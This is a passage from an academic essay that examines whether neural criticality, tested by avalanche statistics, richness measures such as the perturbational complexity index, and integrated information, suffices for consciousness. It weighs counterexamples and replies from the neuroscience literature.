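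Touboul and Destexhe (2015), in *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, derive this result and show that the assumption of equal time hardly matters in a large population. This is because, with thousands of neurons, a silent bin is likely only when every neuron's rate is close to zero, and most distributions of rates are nearly flat over such a narrow range.

A real population can't spend equal time at every level up to infinity, so the power law must end somewhere. If λ never exceeds 5, it ends at roughly e⁵, or 150 bins, which is still long enough that an experimenter could find it convincing.

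Priesemann and Shriki simulated an even simpler case. One of their populations had only four firing rates, in the ratio 1:2:5:10, and kept each for about four minutes. Its avalanche sizes and durations followed approximate power laws with exponents near 1.5 and 2, over almost two orders of magnitude. Pooling real data can also produce a power law. None of 12 recordings from macaques had one in avalanche sizes, but the pooled recordings did, over more than two orders of magnitude, because their average firing rates differed.

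In the population with four rates, mean avalanche size grew in proportion to duration, whereas exponents of 1.5 and 2 require it to grow as the square of duration. Checking whether the exponents agree would therefore have distinguished this population from a critical system.

### Noise that crosses a threshold

Avalanche exponents can agree with one another even in a system that isn't critical, as a coin-tossing example shows. A running total starts at zero, rises by one for each head and falls by one for each tail. Each excursion away from zero counts as an avalanche, with heights below zero treated as positive. Its duration is the number of tosses before the total returns to zero, and its size is the sum of the heights along the way.

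The probability that an excursion lasts *T* tosses falls as *T*^(−3/2). Its typical height grows as the square root of *T*, so its size grows as *T* × *T*^(1/2), or *T*^(3/2). The exponents agree only if the size exponent is 4/3. Beggs (2022), in *Addressing skepticism of the critical brain hypothesis*, simulated two billion tosses and measured exponents of 1.32 for size, 1.49 for duration and 1.50 for the growth of size with duration. These agreed to within 3 percent, and the avalanche shapes collapsed onto one curve.

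These numbers are very close to the exponents of the untrained networks that Ghavasieh and colleagues studied, which were 1.34 and 1.53. The avalanches in those networks were also excursions, stretches of layers in which the signal stayed stronger than at the input. The signal may wander up and down much like the coin's running total, which would make the networks' success on the stricter tests less surprising.

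Electrode recordings raise a related problem, because researchers often define an event as a peak beyond some threshold. Touboul and Destexhe simulated the voltage that an electrode would pick up from 5,000 neurons. The durations of the resulting avalanches followed a power law with an exponent near 1.5 whether the neurons fired in irregular bursts, fired almost independently, or were replaced with random spikes at a constant rate. At least with this kind of measurement, researchers can infer very little about the underlying network from the power law.

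### Cascades that overlap

A network can also have a branching ratio of exactly one while far from its critical point. *Neutral theory and scale-free neural dynamics* (Martinello, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a network where many cascades run at once.

Suppose each active unit switches off at an average rate of 1 per second and tries to activate other units at a rate of 2 per second. An attempt succeeds only if the target is inactive. Activity settles with half the units active, because half the attempts then fail and units switch on as often as they switch off. Once activity has settled, each unit in a new cascade activates one other unit on average before switching off, so the cascade has a branching ratio of one.

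This result does not depend on the rate being 2. At a rate of 4, three-quarters of the units would be active and only a quarter of the attempts would succeed, which again leaves one successful activation per unit. The critical point is at a rate of 1, where activity can only just sustain itself. Martinello and colleagues simulated 10,000 units at a rate of 2 and found exponents of 3/2 and 2. They call the dynamics neutral, a term from population genetics, because no cascade has an advantage over the others.

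These power laws are visible only if one knows which unit activated which. The researchers also studied a more realistic model with 3,000 spiking neurons, which switches abruptly between quiet and active states and so lacks a critical point of the usual kind. Grouping its spikes by cause gave the same two exponents, but grouping them into time bins, as Beggs and Plenz had, merged separate cascades and made the distributions exponential.

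Experimenters can usually group activity only by time bins, so neutral dynamics is a poor explanation of the power laws they report. Beggs adds that neutral dynamics is hard to reconcile with experiments in which disturbed networks return towards the critical point. But the example shows that even a perfect measurement of which neuron activated which wouldn't establish criticality.

### Testing the tests

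Touboul and Destexhe made the most sustained challenge to the avalanche tests, using two models. One was Nicolas Brunel's standard simulation of cortex, with 1,000 neurons, four-fifths of them excitatory. They set inhibition high, so that each burst of activity triggered enough inhibition to silence the network. The other model had 2,000 unconnected neurons whose shared firing rate followed a random signal that tends to return to its average. Whenever the signal dropped below zero, all the neurons stopped firing.

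Both models produced power laws in avalanche size and duration that passed a statistical test of fit, and in both the rescaled avalanche shapes collapsed onto a common curve. The Brunel network gave similar results at 30 randomly chosen settings within the same regime. It recovered from a disturbance in about 2 milliseconds, so it showed no critical slowing down.

The exponents, however, did not agree with each other. The table compares these models with Beggs's coin.

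| System | Size exponent | Duration exponent | Growth of size with duration, predicted | Growth of size with duration, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunel network | 1.42 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 1.50 |
| Unconnected neurons with a shared rate | 1.47 | 1.9 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| Coin tosses | 1.32 | 1.49 | 1.53 | 1.50 |

Touboul and Destexhe therefore proposed agreement among exponents as a possible way to distinguish critical systems from non-critical ones. *Theoretical foundations of studying criticality in the brain* goes further, treating avalanche exponents as irrelevant to the critical brain hypothesis unless they satisfy this relation. The Brazilian team that studied anaesthetized rats used the relation as their main test and cited Touboul and Destexhe in support.

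In *Is there sufficient evidence for criticality in cortical systems?*, Destexhe and Touboul objected to this use of their work. In their models, the relation fails in the tails of the distributions, among the largest avalanches of a very large system. Experimenters have too few large avalanches to measure those tails, so they fit the power law only up to a cutoff, which in the Brazilian study could be as low as 15 to 25 time bins.

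The two critics repeated that procedure on their own models. All 32,000 distributions passed the comparison with a lognormal curve. For a range of cutoffs, the exponents were also statistically consistent with the relation, so the Brazilian team's method would have classified both models as critical. The relation might still be a good test of infinite systems, but over the range that experimenters can observe, a system can satisfy it without being critical.

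Destexhe and Touboul consider it an open question whether the brain is critical. They also warn against inferring that it is not critical if it fails to satisfy the relation, since the relation applies to a particular class of critical systems and nobody has shown that brains belong to it.

### Beggs's defence

Beggs accepts that simple models can pass the tests, and uses the coin example himself to make the point as strongly as possible. He replies that living networks have other properties that these models lack.

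Touboul and Destexhe found that the entropy of the Brunel network's activity was high throughout its irregular regimes and did not peak at a transition. Beggs instead measured mutual information, which is high only when different stimuli produce different responses and the same stimulus reliably produces the same response.

Beggs switched off the random input and activated a group of neurons once. With weak inhibition the activity exploded, and with strong inhibition it soon died out. In between, when inhibitory connections were about three times as strong as excitatory ones, it faded very slowly. Mutual information peaked at nearly the same setting, so the Brunel network appears to have a critical point and to transmit information best there. But Touboul and Destexhe had found their avalanches with inhibition five times as strong as excitation and with constant outside input. Beggs's result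 therefore doesn't show that their network was critical, yet it passed the avalanche tests.

The more important part of Beggs's defence is that the statistics come from different sources. In the unconnected models they come from the noise, and there are no connections to remove. In the Brunel network near its critical point, halving the number of connections destroyed the power law. Drugs that block communication between neurons also destroy it in slices of cortex, and drugs that strengthen or weaken inhibition push the cortex of living animals away from it. Beggs concludes that criticality in these networks is emergent, meaning it arises from interactions among many neurons.

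This is good evidence that neurons in a dish don't merely follow a shared input, especially as an isolated culture has no outside world to supply one. It is less decisive for a whole brain, where one region can drive another through the same synapses that the drug affects. *The fractal brain* helps somewhat by arguing that outside stimuli only perturb the cortex's own ongoing activity and that the input the cortex receives through the thalamus is very weak.

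Beggs also points out that brain activity has long-range correlations in time, whereas coin tosses are independent. The Hurst exponent is typically between 0.55 and 0.85 in human EEG, compared with 0.5 for coin tosses. But Beggs acknowledges that a critical branching process, the standard example of a critical system, doesn't produce such long correlations either unless the model includes something extra, such as plasticity that regulates activity. Long-range correlations therefore can't be a general test of criticality.

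Priesemann and Shriki object that the random signal in Touboul and Destexhe's unconnected model changed extremely slowly compared with the time bins, which made the signal itself almost critical. The neurons' statistics may have come from that signal. This can't explain every case, since four fixed firing rates are enough to produce approximate power laws. But it makes the simplest explanation harder to identify, because if something has to supply the slow fluctuations, a critical network is an obvious candidate.

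Both sides recommend similar experiments. Priesemann and Shriki suggest giving the system small, controlled disturbances and checking whether these set off avalanches with the predicted distribution. Beggs recommends blocking the source of randomness, then cutting connections, to see which of the two the statistics depend on. Analysing passive recordings cannot replace these experiments, because an elaborate enough input could make unconnected neurons reproduce the activity of a critical network spike for spike.

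### Time bins and missing neurons

Avalanche statistics also depend on how researchers record and count activity. The width of the time bins, for example, affects both the exponents and the branching ratio. For random spikes at a constant rate, Priesemann and Shriki's formula gives a branching ratio of about 0.77 when the bins are as wide as the average interval between spikes. When the bins are one and a half times that wide, it gives 1, the value for a critical branching process, so the choice of bin width can make noise look critical.

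Varying the bin width is a useful check. As bins get wider, the size distribution flattens for independent neurons with a shared input, but hardly changes for a critical branching process, where long silences separate the avalanches. Hartley, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Identification of Criticality in Neuronal Avalanches*, note that a living network receives input even while it is still active, so real brains may lack such silences. An exponent that changes with bin width, as it did for Beggs and Plenz, is therefore a reason to doubt criticality but doesn't rule it out.

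Researchers also record only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a brain, which can make avalanches appear in the data where none exist. If 1,000 independent neurons each fire in 1 percent of time bins, the whole population is silent in about one bin in 23,000, so almost no gaps divide the activity into avalanches. If researchers record only 60 of those neurons, 55 percent of the bins are silent, and the same activity breaks up into many short avalanches.

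Recording only some of the neurons also changes the slope. Touboul and Destexhe took random subsets of 500, 250 and 125 neurons from a Brunel network of 1,000. Smaller subsets gave steeper distributions and shifted the cutoff. A measured exponent of 1.5 might therefore correspond to a different exponent in the full network, and two laboratories that record different numbers of neurons can't compare exponents directly.

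The tests can also fail a system that is critical. In *Identification of criticality in neuronal avalanches*, Taylor, Hartley and colleagues (2012) calculated the exact distribution of avalanche sizes in a small network they had designed to be critical. The distribution approximates a power law only for avalanches much smaller than the square root of the number of neurons, which is about 28 in a network of 800. Over a wider range it follows a different curve, so a rigorous statistical test could correctly reject the power law and lead a researcher to wrongly reject criticality.

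### What the reply saves and what it costs

The reply weakens some of the counterexamples, such as the small LSTMs of Ren and Feng. A defender can also reasonably say that the 32-neuron chip hasn't passed enough tests to prove it is near-critical.

This reply defends criticality, but it makes the case for avalanche statistics much weaker. Grains in a sandpile at least cause other grains to move. In Touboul and Destexhe's unconnected model, 2,000 neurons fire at random with a shared, varying rate, and none affects any other. The model still has the power laws, the collapsing shapes and, with suitable cutoffs, exponents that agree. Anyone who thinks that passing these tests is enough for consciousness therefore has to attribute consciousness to this model.

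Avalanche statistics are also weaker evidence of consciousness when they are only one step in the argument for it. Suppose a system is as likely to be critical as not, and that 90 percent of critical systems pass a test. If only 10 percent of non-critical systems pass, then a pass raises the probability of criticality from 50 to 90 percent. If 60 percent of non-critical systems pass, it rises only to 60 percent. Nobody knows the real percentages, but each new example of a non-critical system that passes is a reason to lower our estimate of how likely a passing system is to be critical. The step from criticality to consciousness adds further uncertainty.

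Avalanche measures might still be a useful marker of consciousness in patients, whatever causes the avalanches. But ConCrit explains the marker by distance from a critical point, and a drug might change avalanches by altering slow, shared fluctuations in firing without changing that distance. Stimulating the brain with a magnetic pulse, as the perturbational complexity index requires, is closer to the experiments that Priesemann and Shriki recommend than any analysis of resting EEG.

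This reply does not work against systems whose critical point we know from theory, such as the random-neighbour sandpile, because that knowledge does not depend on avalanche tests. Taylor and colleagues likewise derived the critical point of their network from its equations. The network is critical when the strength of the connections equals the rate at which neurons switch off.

Even the coin may belong on this list. Beggs notes that its statistics appear only when it is exactly fair, so it sits at a boundary between two kinds of behaviour, and he grants that such a process might be critical in some sense. If it is, the coin is another critical system that nobody thinks is conscious, rather than a non-critical system that mimics one.

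A defender could respond that only emergent criticality counts. That would exclude the coin and the unconnected neurons, but not the sandpile, whose avalanches consist entirely of interactions and would stop if grains could no longer pass from one site to another. Beggs's own examples of emergent criticality include both networks of neurons and a piece of iron. So the defender still has to say what a brain has that iron at its critical temperature lacks.

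## The reply that richness is also required

A defender of criticality can concede that avalanches are not enough and propose that consciousness also requires richness, meaning many structured, distinguishable states. A brain seems to have far more of these states than a piece of iron at its critical temperature. Avalanches in a sandpile vary in size but don't represent anything. In a waking brain, seeing a friend's face produces different activity from remembering a holiday, and the brain can distinguish the two.

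The idea is older than ConCrit. *Whole-Brain Models to Explore Altered States of Consciousness from the Bottom Up* describes Robin Carhart-Harris's entropic brain hypothesis, the hypothesis that the richness of experience depends on the repertoire of states the brain can explore. Algom and colleagues treat this repertoire as a capacity. It depends on how many states a person's brain could enter, even though she may be using few of them while she stares at a blank wall.

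Algom and colleagues also expect richness to peak near criticality, but the second condition is still needed, because a system can be richer at its critical point than anywhere else and still have little richness. The reply therefore needs an absolute threshold for richness and a way to measure it.

### Two ways to measure variety

The first measure is the Shannon entropy of the repertoire. If pattern *i* occurs with probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy in bits is

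*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

If a system produces one pattern half the time and two others a quarter of the time each, its entropy is 1.5 bits. The order of the patterns does not affect the entropy.

Lempel–Ziv complexity, which measures how hard one particular sequence is to compress, does depend on order. An algorithm scans the sequence from left to right and ends a phrase as soon as it forms a string that has not occurred before. The sequence 0101010101010101 has three phrases, because everything after the first 0 and the first 1 repeats what came earlier. The sequence 0110001011101001 also has eight zeros and eight ones but has seven phrases.

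*Stimulus Set Meaningfulness and Neurophysiological Differentiation*, a brain-imaging study, used Lempel–Ziv complexity for this reason. If a volunteer sees the same picture alternating with a black screen, the zeros and ones in the record of her brain activity may be evenly mixed, which gives high entropy, but the record is still easy to compress because it contains only two patterns.

The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. Algom and colleagues point out that a system may produce one very complex response without having many responses available. For example, a music box may have a long and irregular tune, but it plays the same one every time.

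### The perturbational complexity index

Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) introduced the perturbational complexity index (PCI) in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. The index applies Lempel–Ziv compression to the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. In their main example, they averaged the EEG from 60 electrodes over 150 pulses and estimated which parts of the cortex had produced the signal. They then marked each place and moment in the first 300 milliseconds after the pulse with a 1 if the response was statistically significant and a 0 if it was not.

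This gives a grid of *L* zeros and ones. If the grid contains *c* phrases, and *H* is the entropy of its mixture of zeros and ones, then

PCI = *c* log₂ *L* / (*L* × *H*).

The division puts grids of different sizes on the same scale. A random grid with a million entries, half of them ones, has about 50,000 phrases and a PCI of about 1. A grid with the same size and proportion of ones but half as many phrases has a PCI of about 0.5.

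When one volunteer was awake, the pulse set off different activity in different areas at different times, and her PCI was 0.51. In dreamless sleep, the same pulse produced a brief, local response, and her PCI fell to 0.21. A much stronger pulse during sleep reached most of the cortex, but many areas responded in the same way for a few hundred milliseconds. The grid was therefore large but repetitive, and her PCI was only 0.23.

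Casali and colleagues tested the index in 208 sessions with 52 people.

| State | Range of PCI |
|---|---|
| Awake, healthy | 0.44–0.67 |
| Locked-in syndrome (aware, able to communicate only with the eyes) | 0.51–0.62 |
| Minimally conscious state | 0.32–0.49 |
| Vegetative state | 0.19–0.31 |
| Non-REM sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Deep anaesthesia with one of three drugs | 0.12–0.31 |

The locked-in patients are the most impressive case, since they could hardly move but scored as high as healthy people.

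Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, then calibrated PCI on people whose own reports could confirm whether they had been conscious. This benchmark group included 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* gives the resulting cutoff as 0.31.

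*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* tested the cutoff on 24 new patients. Eleven of the 12 in a minimally conscious state scored above it. Of the 11 who seemed unaware, seven scored below it and four above. Those four may be conscious but unable to show it, as Casarotto and colleagues suggest for similar patients, or the index may be wrong about them, and their behaviour can't show which is true.

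PCI is therefore a very good marker of consciousness in human patients, and noise does not easily distort it. According to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, it measures the compressibility of the deterministic response, the part that the pulse causes. Averaging 150 trials shrinks unrelated random activity by a factor of about 12, and the significance test removes most of what is left.

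These steps are essential because compression alone gives noise a high score. *Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli* tested a closely related measure on random strings with different proportions of zeros and ones, and every string scored 1. So anyone who calculates the index for a new kind of system has to repeat the pulse many times and test the average, rather than just compress a single recording.

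### Why avalanches do not determine richness

Every avalanche test uses only the number of active units at each moment, not which units are active, so two systems can have identical avalanche statistics but very different repertoires.

Suppose two systems each have 32 units, with one unit active at each step. Both produce avalanches of 1 to 32 units, whose sizes follow a power law with exponent 3/2. In the first system, an avalanche of size n always consists of units 1 to n. The second system picks n units at random and activates them in numerical order.

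The sizes, durations and shapes of avalanches are the same in both systems. But the first system has only one avalanche pattern of size 16, while the second has about 600 million. Over all sizes, the entropy of the patterns is 3.1 bits in the first system and 14.6 bits in the second. The first is therefore about as varied as a system with nine equally frequent patterns, and the second is about as varied as a system with 24,000.

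Something similar seems to happen in real brains. Ping and colleagues describe evidence that avalanche sizes keep their scale-free distribution in non-REM sleep, when PCI falls to less than half its waking value. They also report that under propofol the brain moves among fewer patterns of connectivity, although the timing of these patterns remains scale-free. A measure of richness can therefore distinguish states that some scale-free statistics can't, which is a good reason to take the reply seriously.

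### Critical avalanches in a chaotic network

Researchers often appeal to the edge of chaos to explain why criticality should make a network rich. In a stable network, the effects of different inputs fade until the network's state no longer shows which input it received. In a chaotic network, two nearly identical inputs soon lead to unrelated states. At the boundary between the two, a network can keep different inputs distinct and still respond to similar inputs in similar ways.

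This explanation applies to avalanches only if a network with critical avalanches is also at the edge of chaos. Kanders and Stoop (2018), in *Is cortical criticality unique?*, found a network that had critical avalanches but was not at the edge of chaos. They simulated 128 neurons, four-fifths of them excitatory, each sending connections to five others. One neuron fired on its own, and all of them received sparse random input. Earlier models in which critical avalanches and the edge of chaos coincided had used simplified units with no dynamics of their own, whereas Kanders and Stoop used a model neuron that can reproduce nearly all the firing patterns of real neurons.

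They then strengthened all the connections together. At one setting, avalanche sizes and durations followed power laws with exponents of 2.41 and 2.93. These imply that mean size grows as duration to the power 1.37, the value Kanders and Stoop measured. The shapes of the longer avalanches also collapsed onto one curve, though noisily. With weaker connections the distributions were exponential, and with stronger ones there were too many large avalanches for a power law.

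To test for chaos, they calculated the largest Lyapunov exponent. If the two transitions coincided, the exponent would be negative below the critical setting, zero at it and positive above it. Instead it was 17.8 per second both below and at the critical setting, and 16.4 above it. At 17.8 per second, a tiny difference between two states of the network doubles about every 39 milliseconds, so the network was clearly chaotic throughout.

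The chaos came from the individual neurons. The neuron that fired on its own had an exponent of 20 per second even without input from the network, and stronger connections made more neurons fire chaotically. The avalanches depended on how activity spread through the network, and the experimenters could change that spread without removing this source of chaos.

Kanders and Stoop also calculated an upper limit on how fast the network produces entropy. The limit was 28 per second below the critical setting, 46 at it and 88 above it, so it did not peak where the avalanches were critical. This is only weak evidence against a peak in richness, because the 88 had a standard deviation of 54 and the calculation includes differences far too small to tell one firing pattern from another.

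The network was small, and the power laws covered little more than one order of magnitude. But one clear example is enough to show that the two transitions need not coincide. Algom and colleagues accept that the brain may have several kinds of criticality, with different roles in computation. Someone who thinks criticality matters because it produces richness should therefore measure richness directly instead of inferring it from avalanches.

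### A large repertoire is cheap

If richness were just the number of possible patterns, almost anything would have it. Thirty-two on-off units have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible patterns. Thirty-two fair coins, tossed repeatedly, produce all of them equally often and so reach the maximum entropy of 32 bits. Nobody would call the coins conscious, but a defender of the richness requirement will say that their patterns have no structure.

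But a sandpile's patterns do have structure. On the 3 × 3 grid of the Bak-Tang-Wiesenfeld model, there are 262,144 ways to place zero to three grains on each site, but only 100,352 of them keep occurring in the long run. This number is the determinant of the 9 × 9 matrix that describes how toppling sites pass grains to each other. In these arrangements, for example, two neighbouring sites are never both empty, because whichever toppled last gave the other a grain.

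The 100,352 arrangements are equally frequent in the long run, so this tiny pile has an entropy of 16.6 bits, more than either of the 32-unit systems above. A 100 × 100 pile has about 17,000 bits. The arrangement also determines whether another grain causes ten topplings or none. A defender who wants to exclude the sandpile needs a notion of structure that its arrangements don't satisfy.

### Structure and meaning

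One option is to require a balance between order and randomness. Ping and colleagues distinguish type I complexity, which is highest for pure noise, from type II complexity, which multiplies a signal's disorder by its distance from complete disorder. In the simplest version, a signal with disorder *h*, on a scale from 0 to 1, scores *h*(1 − *h*). A constant signal and pure noise both score zero, and the score is highest at *h* = 0.5.

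This definition doesn't mention consciousness, but it is easy to satisfy. A biased coin that comes up heads 11 percent of the time has an entropy of 0.5 bits per toss, so it gets the highest possible score in the simplest version of the definition, even though its tosses are independent.

Type II complexity also fits the human evidence poorly. Ping and colleagues report that it falls not only under propofol but also during REM sleep and under ketamine, when people often dream. They conclude that it probably tracks wakefulness. Type I complexity matches experience better, since it stays high in REM sleep and under ketamine, but noise scores highest on it.

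A second option is to count only patterns that carry information about an input. The usual measure is mutual information, the entropy of the responses minus the entropy that remains once we know the input. The mutual information is 3 bits if eight equally frequent stimuli each always produce their own pattern, and zero if the patterns are random. This option fits Algom and colleagues' description of structured patterns that a system can express in response to inputs, and it excludes the coins.

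The richness requirement does not exclude simple machines. A camera with 32 black-or-white pixels can carry up to 32 bits about the scene in front of it. Cramer's chip must also carry information about its input, because it could not have counted pulses otherwise.

The defender may answer that the camera's patterns mean something to us but nothing to the camera. That seems right, but "meaningful to the system" is ambiguous. It might mean that the patterns affect what the system does later, in which case the sandpile's arrangements are meaningful to it. Or it might mean that the patterns help the system get what it needs, as hunger helps an animal. The second reading is more promising, and biologists could study it without first deciding which animals are conscious. But it excludes the sandpile because a sandpile has no needs, however many patterns it has, and the reply then becomes a version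 of the view that consciousness requires life.

Finally, "meaningful to the system" might mean that the system experiences the pattern as being about something. This excludes the sandpile only by assuming that it isn't conscious, because we would have to know whether a system was conscious before we could decide whether it was rich.

Experiments with meaningful stimuli don't remove the ambiguity, because the people in them already understand what they see and hear. *Sensory modality defines the relation between EEG Lempel–Ziv diversity and meaningfulness* reports that the relation between variety of brain activity and meaning depends on which sense the stimulus reaches, so even in people, variety is not a simple measure of meaning.

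### Measuring richness on a chip

Engineers could still test whether a chip is rich in the senses that don't presuppose consciousness. Entropy is the hardest of these to estimate, because there are so many possible patterns. Cramer and colleagues recorded each network for 104 seconds, which gives 20,800 patterns in steps of 5 milliseconds. An estimate based on counting how often each pattern occurred could not exceed 14.3 bits, even if the true entropy of the 32 neurons were 30 bits. The experimenters would need much longer recordings or a statistical model of the patterns.

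Mutual information is more practical. Researchers could choose a set of input sequences, present each one many times and check how reliably they can identify the sequence from the chip's response.

They could also calculate a version of PCI, because the method does not require a magnetic coil. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* describes measuring PCI in rats using electrical pulses delivered inside the brain. The index fell sharply under anaesthesia and correlated with the diversity of activity patterns. *Thermodynamics of consciousness* describes a variant that uses the spikes of small groups of neurons, which are similar to the output of a spiking chip.

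On a chip, the experimenters would send the same extra pulse to a few synapses at least 150 times, average the responses, mark the significant ones and compress the result. They would also need a control without the pulse. *Strength-dependent perturbation of whole-brain model working in different regimes*, which applied the index to a simulated brain, compared each score with the background level of the undisturbed model. Repeating the procedure with weak and strong outside input would show whether the chip's responses become more complex near its critical point.

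The experimenters could not apply the human cutoff of 0.31, which is as meaningless for a chip as for a sandpile. Even in mice, a different version of the index produces numbers on another scale. *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* reports averages of 45.5 in awake mice and 16.5 in the same mice under anaesthesia. Researchers can interpret those numbers by comparing the same animal awake and anaesthetized, but they cannot make that comparison with a chip.

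High scores on the index also occur without a brain. In *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, a computer model of the brain had a significantly higher PCI in its wake-like condition than in simulated sleep or anaesthesia. A defender can reply that a simulated response is not a physical one, as with the simulated sandpile. That reply would not work for a chip whose circuits physically responded to the pulse in complex ways. The defender would then have to accept that the chip might be conscious or look for a further condition.

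## The reply that integration is also required

A chip could respond to a pulse in complex ways and still consist of several unrelated circuits in one housing. Many theorists think consciousness requires more unity than that. A person who looks at a painting while listening to music has one experience that includes both. If one person looks at the painting and another hears the music in a separate room, neither has an experience that includes both, even though both brains may be near-critical and together have a vast repertoire of states.

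Avalanche statistics and richness would not show whether a system is split into parts that never interact. Suppose we have two separate 3 × 3 sandpiles and drop each new grain on one of them at random. Every avalanche stays within one pile, so the pair has exactly the same distributions of avalanche sizes and durations as a single pile. Its richness, measured by the entropy of its arrangements, is twice as large, at 33.2 bits instead of 16.6. The pair therefore does at least as well as one pile on both measures, even though its two halves are not integrated.

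In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) treat unity as one of five properties that every experience must have. Someone who looks around a bedroom sees its left and right sides in one experience, not two. Tononi developed integrated information theory from such observations, and he and Boly infer that the physical basis of an experience must be unified too. This inference is open to doubt, because a cause need not resemble its effect. But a defender of criticality who accepts it can require a conscious system to be integrated as well as critical and rich.

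### Information that only the whole has

One way to measure integration is to ask how well a system's present state predicts its future, then subtract the predictions that its parts could make separately. If we divide a system *X* into parts *A* and *B*, the measure is

φ = *I*(*X*) − *I*(*A*) − *I*(*B*),

where *I*(*X*) is the mutual information between the state of *X* now and its state a fixed number of steps later. Researchers call this a whole-minus-sum measure. They calculate it for every way of dividing the system in two and keep the value for the weakest partition, the one across which the parts have least to do with each other. A split that separates one unit from all the rest tends to give a low value whatever the wiring, so they first divide each value by the entropy of the less variable part to make the comparison fair.

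Suppose two units can each be on or off, and at every step each copies the other's previous state. We set both initial states by tossing fair coins, so the pair has four equally likely states. Each of these determines the next exactly, so the whole carries 2 bits about its own future. But each unit's next state depends only on the other unit, so its present state carries no information about its own future. The measure is therefore 2 − 0 − 0 = 2 bits. If each unit kept its own state instead, each would carry 1 bit about its own future, and the measure would be 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

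The result depends on the units' starting states and the time interval as well as the wiring. If the copying units always start out alike, both on or both off, each unit's present state predicts its own next state perfectly. The whole then carries only 1 bit, and the formula subtracts that bit twice, giving −1. After two steps, each copying unit has its original state back, so the pair has no integration over that interval.

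A positive value doesn't even prove that the parts interact. Two unconnected neurons can produce one if they share a slowly changing input. For example, the input might be strong half the time and weak the other half, with each neuron firing with probability 0.7 in a time step when it is strong and 0.3 when it is weak. The two neurons' activity together gives more evidence about the input than either's alone, so the pair's activity predicts its future slightly better than you would expect from how well each neuron predicts its own.

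| Two units | Whole (bits) | Each part (bits) | Measure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy each other, set by separate coins | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Keep their own states, set by separate coins | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy each other, always start alike | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Copy each other, set by separate coins, measured over two steps | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Unconnected, shared slow input | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The unconnected neurons are a small version of the populations that produced convincing avalanches in Priesemann and Shriki's work. A shared input can therefore make a population look integrated as well as critical, at least by this measure.

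### Integration as causal power

Integrated information theory avoids the problem by starting from causes instead of observed correlations. In the theory's current form, integration is calculated from what each unit would do if someone set the system to each of its possible states. The calculation compares the intact system with versions in which some of the connections are cut, so that they transmit only noise. The system's integration is how much the least disruptive cut changes what its present state implies about its past and future.

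The two unconnected neurons score zero because they have no connection to cut. In the copying pair, every cut makes a difference, and the wiring is the same whether or not the units start out alike.

Φ has stood for several quantities. Ruan and Li (2024), in *Two Levels of Integrated Information Theory*, describe how it was first based on mutual information and then on three successive measures of the distance between probability distributions. A system with a high Φ in one version may therefore not have a high Φ in another, and a whole-minus-sum value is at best an approximation to any of them. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes a related division between "weak" integrated information theory, in which researchers look for measurable correlates of integration in the brain, and the "strong" theory, which identifies experiences with causal structures.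 Whole-minus-sum measures suit the weak theory, but a defender who wants to exclude every unconscious system needs something more like the strong one.

The causal version excludes one of the better counterexamples to sufficiency, the untrained networks of Ghavasieh and colleagues. Signals in these networks pass only from each layer to the next, so later layers can't affect earlier ones. This means there is always a cut that makes no difference, and the network as a whole has zero integration. Excluding these networks helps the defender because they passed the stricter avalanche tests.

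The theory also addresses the worry that a critical cortex would contain countless overlapping experiences. Under its exclusion postulate, only the most integrated of several overlapping sets of units is conscious. A small patch of cortex would then have no experience of its own while it was part of a larger, more integrated set.

But integrated information theory and ConCrit concern different kinds of property. Tononi and Boly identify an experience with a causal structure that exists at one moment, lasting perhaps 30 milliseconds in the brain, and deny that an experience is a process. Avalanches are processes, and avalanche statistics describe thousands of them. A defender of ConCrit who adds integration as a requirement therefore needs evidence that integration and criticality occur together, and an account of what criticality still contributes.

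### A critical network with human wiring

Tagliazucchi (2017), in *The signatures of conscious access and phenomenology*, looked for such a connection in a simulated cortex. The model's 998 regions are connected according to a map averaged from brain scans of five healthy men. Each region is inactive, active or resting. An inactive region becomes active when the combined strength of the connections from its active neighbours exceeds a threshold. An active region rests at the next step, and a resting region has a one-in-ten chance at each step of becoming inactive again.

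Tagliazucchi started activity in the visual or auditory cortex, to mimic the arrival of a stimulus, and varied how easily the activity spread. When it spread weakly, it died out after a brief sweep. The critical point was between this and the other extreme, where activity spread so easily that many regions were active at any moment.

Calculating Φ exactly was infeasible, because 998 regions can be divided into two groups in about 10³⁰⁰ ways. Tagliazucchi reduced this number to 31 by sorting the regions into six modules with dense internal connections, then averaged the activity within each module and calculated a whole-minus-sum Φ for the six averages over an interval of three steps.

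Φ peaked close to the critical point wherever the activity began. The mutual information between pairs of regions also peaked there in almost every case, including for regions far apart. This makes sense if weak spreading carries little information between modules and very strong spreading keeps every module active regardless of the state of the others.

Averaging over each module could hide a lack of integration within it. The modules contain about 166 regions on average, and the calculation would not detect whether one consisted of two independent halves. The measure also relies on observed activity, although the modules do influence one another in this case.

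Tagliazucchi concludes that critical spreading is a sufficient condition for the complex dynamics characteristic of consciousness. This claim is only about dynamics, but it is still too strong. If we removed all the connections between modules and tuned each module to its own critical point, activity would spread critically within each module, but the network as a whole would have no integration. The simulation supports the narrower claim that a network with this wiring is most integrated near its critical point.

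### Five magnets in a network

In *The Emergence of Integrated Information, Complexity, and ‘Consciousness’ at Criticality*, Popiel, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2020) used Φ as defined in the third version of integrated information theory. They used physicists' standard model of a magnet, in which each unit is an arrow pointing up or down. They created 159 networks of only five units each, with every unit connected to every other at a random strength. They simulated each network at 200 temperatures and calculated Φ from the probabilities of moving between the network's states.

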